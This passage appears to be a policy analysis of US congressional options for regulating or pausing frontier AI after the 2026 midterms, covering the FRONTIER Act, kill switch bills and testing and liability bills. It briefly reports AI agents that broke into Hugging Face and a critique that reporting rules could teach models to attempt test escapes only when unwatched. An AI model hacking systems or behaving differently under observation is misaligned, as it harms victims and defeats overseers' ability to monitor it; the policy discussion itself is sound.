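The president has shown some signs that he might bargain. Just before the election he said that if Democrats won Congress, "I'll become Mr. Veto," but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals," according to NPR's *Democrats win the Senate, setting up divided government* (2026). In late September he and several AI executives signed a set of voluntary safety commitments. Earlier that month, Vice President JD Vance had said that companies "building Frankenstein" should stop on their own.

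But the causes of Trump's earlier reversals are missing here. He came around on prison reform after Jared Kushner had worked on him from inside the White House, and on the Epstein files when he was about to lose a House vote. Bannon is a former adviser with a podcast, and supporters of a pause are far from winning a vote that Trump couldn't block. Trump has also shown how much he wants the industry's leaders to succeed.

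Even if Trump came to support a pause, he might not be able to order one by himself. He says the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, but it isn't clear that any existing law lets a president stop them from training models. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and AI companies would probably cite that case. Trump could also revoke the order at any time, and he often changes his mind.

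Companies could also agree among themselves to pause, as Vance's remark might suggest, but competitors who do that risk prosecution under antitrust law. Hindustan Times says they would probably need a waiver. Hawley opposes one because he thinks the companies would use it to collude. Although he wants to restrain these companies, his position would make a joint voluntary pause harder.

### Bills that stop short of a pause

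Several narrower AI bills already have sponsors from both parties.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would let the government stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Development, release or internal use of a model | When the commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Operation of an AI system | After certain catastrophic incidents |
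| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Release of an advanced model | When a developer doesn't comply with federal testing |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (R), Chris Murphy (D) | Nothing directly, but courts could make companies pay | After an AI agent hacks someone |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a pause because it is the only one of the four that would let an official suspend development itself. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary would first have to make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, though a provisional order could be based on a preliminary finding. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Hindustan Times.

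The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July show how high that standard is. They seriously damaged security, but nobody died. The secretary could suspend work on the models only after finding that they threatened something far worse. The bill does cover "impending" risks, so the government wouldn't need to wait for a disaster. The Sanders-Casar bill, by contrast, would stop training because of a model's size, without requiring proof that the model was dangerous.

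The FRONTIER Act also sets a higher size threshold, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Sanders-Casar figure (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could reach the Sanders-Casar threshold in about 29 days but would need more than nine months to reach this one.

The bill's routine rules would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* supports the reporting rule but warns that a company required to report every time a model escapes a test could end up training its models to try only when nobody is watching, instead of making them safer. Either response would reduce the number of reports. The paper also criticizes the bill for limiting its strongest powers to catastrophic risk.

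Three Democrats and three Republicans introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and by November it had 11 cosponsors. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, called it "the best proposal (so far)," according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill could be hard to combine with Hawley's approach because it would give licensed auditors broad immunity from lawsuits over harms they assess, as PolicyRisk notes.

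The Kill Switch Act deals with systems that are already running. Developers would have to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The department would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The order could also require moving a hospital or power company that relied on the model to a backup system. A shutdown would help in an emergency, but the developer could begin training a more powerful model the next day.

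Moran, a Texas Republican, recently helped found a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana has his own kill switch bill, which would leave the switch under the companies' control. In September he planned to ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Kennedy thought a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the elections and unlikely before January.

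Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill would require developers to give the Energy Department their code, training data and finished models, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent regulation, which could include licenses and monitoring of computing hardware. A clause reproduced on congress.wiki calls for options to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, including possible nationalization. The bill would give a later Congress much of the information it would need to design a pause, but it would not stop any training itself.

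*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September, writing that evaluations run by the industry "are not enough." Hawley told reporters that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it." Trump might therefore find the bill easier to accept than a new agency.

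Hawley and Murphy's liability bill is furthest from a pause. Hawley said at the September hearing that if an AI agent crashes a hospital's emergency room, the company should be responsible if it designed the agent recklessly. Users who deployed an agent recklessly would also be liable, and prosecutors could charge companies that knew their agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Companies might delay a risky product to avoid such cases, but a company confident in its lawyers and insurance could keep building. Hawley also said he didn't know whether AI threatened human existence.

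### Trahan and Obernolte

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws. LawAI reports that he persuaded Trahan, who said that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had helped convince her. In June they released a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act later came. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

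AI safety groups objected too. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates for AI regulation. He called the override of state laws a "generational mistake," and his group advertised against it in Trahan's home state, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), the group said the July bill was an improvement but still had serious problems.

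After the elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the start of December. She had not formally broken with him, and he could still sign on. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. It would also require more incident reports and make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build new AI.

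Her changes would win over many Democrats who disliked the original, but they would remove much of what Obernolte had wanted. The House could pass the new version without him. In the Senate, it would need votes from at least four Republicans, who would no longer get a single national rule in return. It would then need Trump's signature.

### A cross-party bill or a Democratic one

Carson also co-founded Public First Action, a campaign group with funding from Anthropic, and he thinks supporters of regulation may have to compromise to win votes from both parties. He told Hindustan Times that they could compromise on how easily the government could shut down a model that goes wrong, and on whether a bill should cover only extreme dangers, such as biological weapons, or also liability and children's use of chatbots.

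The existing bills suggest several possible compromises on who decides whether to shut down an AI system. Kennedy would leave the decision to companies, Thune's bill might require a court order, and Lieu and Moran would let an official decide. A judge could protect companies from a careless or political order, which might reassure Republicans. But an AI agent can attack thousands of computers before a court holds a hearing, so a court order requirement would need an exception for emergencies.

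Scope is harder to compromise on because Republicans want different things. A bill limited to extreme dangers might suit Cruz, who prefers light regulation, but it would offer little to Hawley, who cares more about lawsuits and children than about extinction. Adding provisions on lawsuits and children could win Hawley but revive the free speech disputes that have held up the Kids Online Safety Act. Democrats would need both kinds of Republican to reach 11 senators, so a narrow bill looks better suited to winning four votes and Trump's approval.

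In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters supported AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. The House could pass a strong bill in the spring, and Republican senators would then have to explain why they were blocking it. Democrats could also try to attach AI rules to one of the 12 annual spending bills, which Trump needs to keep the government open. That would give them real leverage, but they also want to use those bills to restore health care money, and most would probably put health care first.

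The danger is that Republicans come to see any limit on AI as a Democratic project. Voters who rejected data centers in conservative towns weren't being asked to support a party's bill. A milder law could also hurt the campaign for a pause if Congress treated it as settling the issue. But Republicans might not support a pause however Democrats approached them, and even Hawley hasn't endorsed one.

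Carson told Hindustan Times in September that everyone who seeks the Democratic presidential nomination in 2028 would support "a pause of some kind." If one of them won the presidency, the threat of a veto would end in January 2029, and a Democratic Senate would need only the votes to end debate. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. People who believe him have good reason to seek a smaller law that Trump might sign in 2027.
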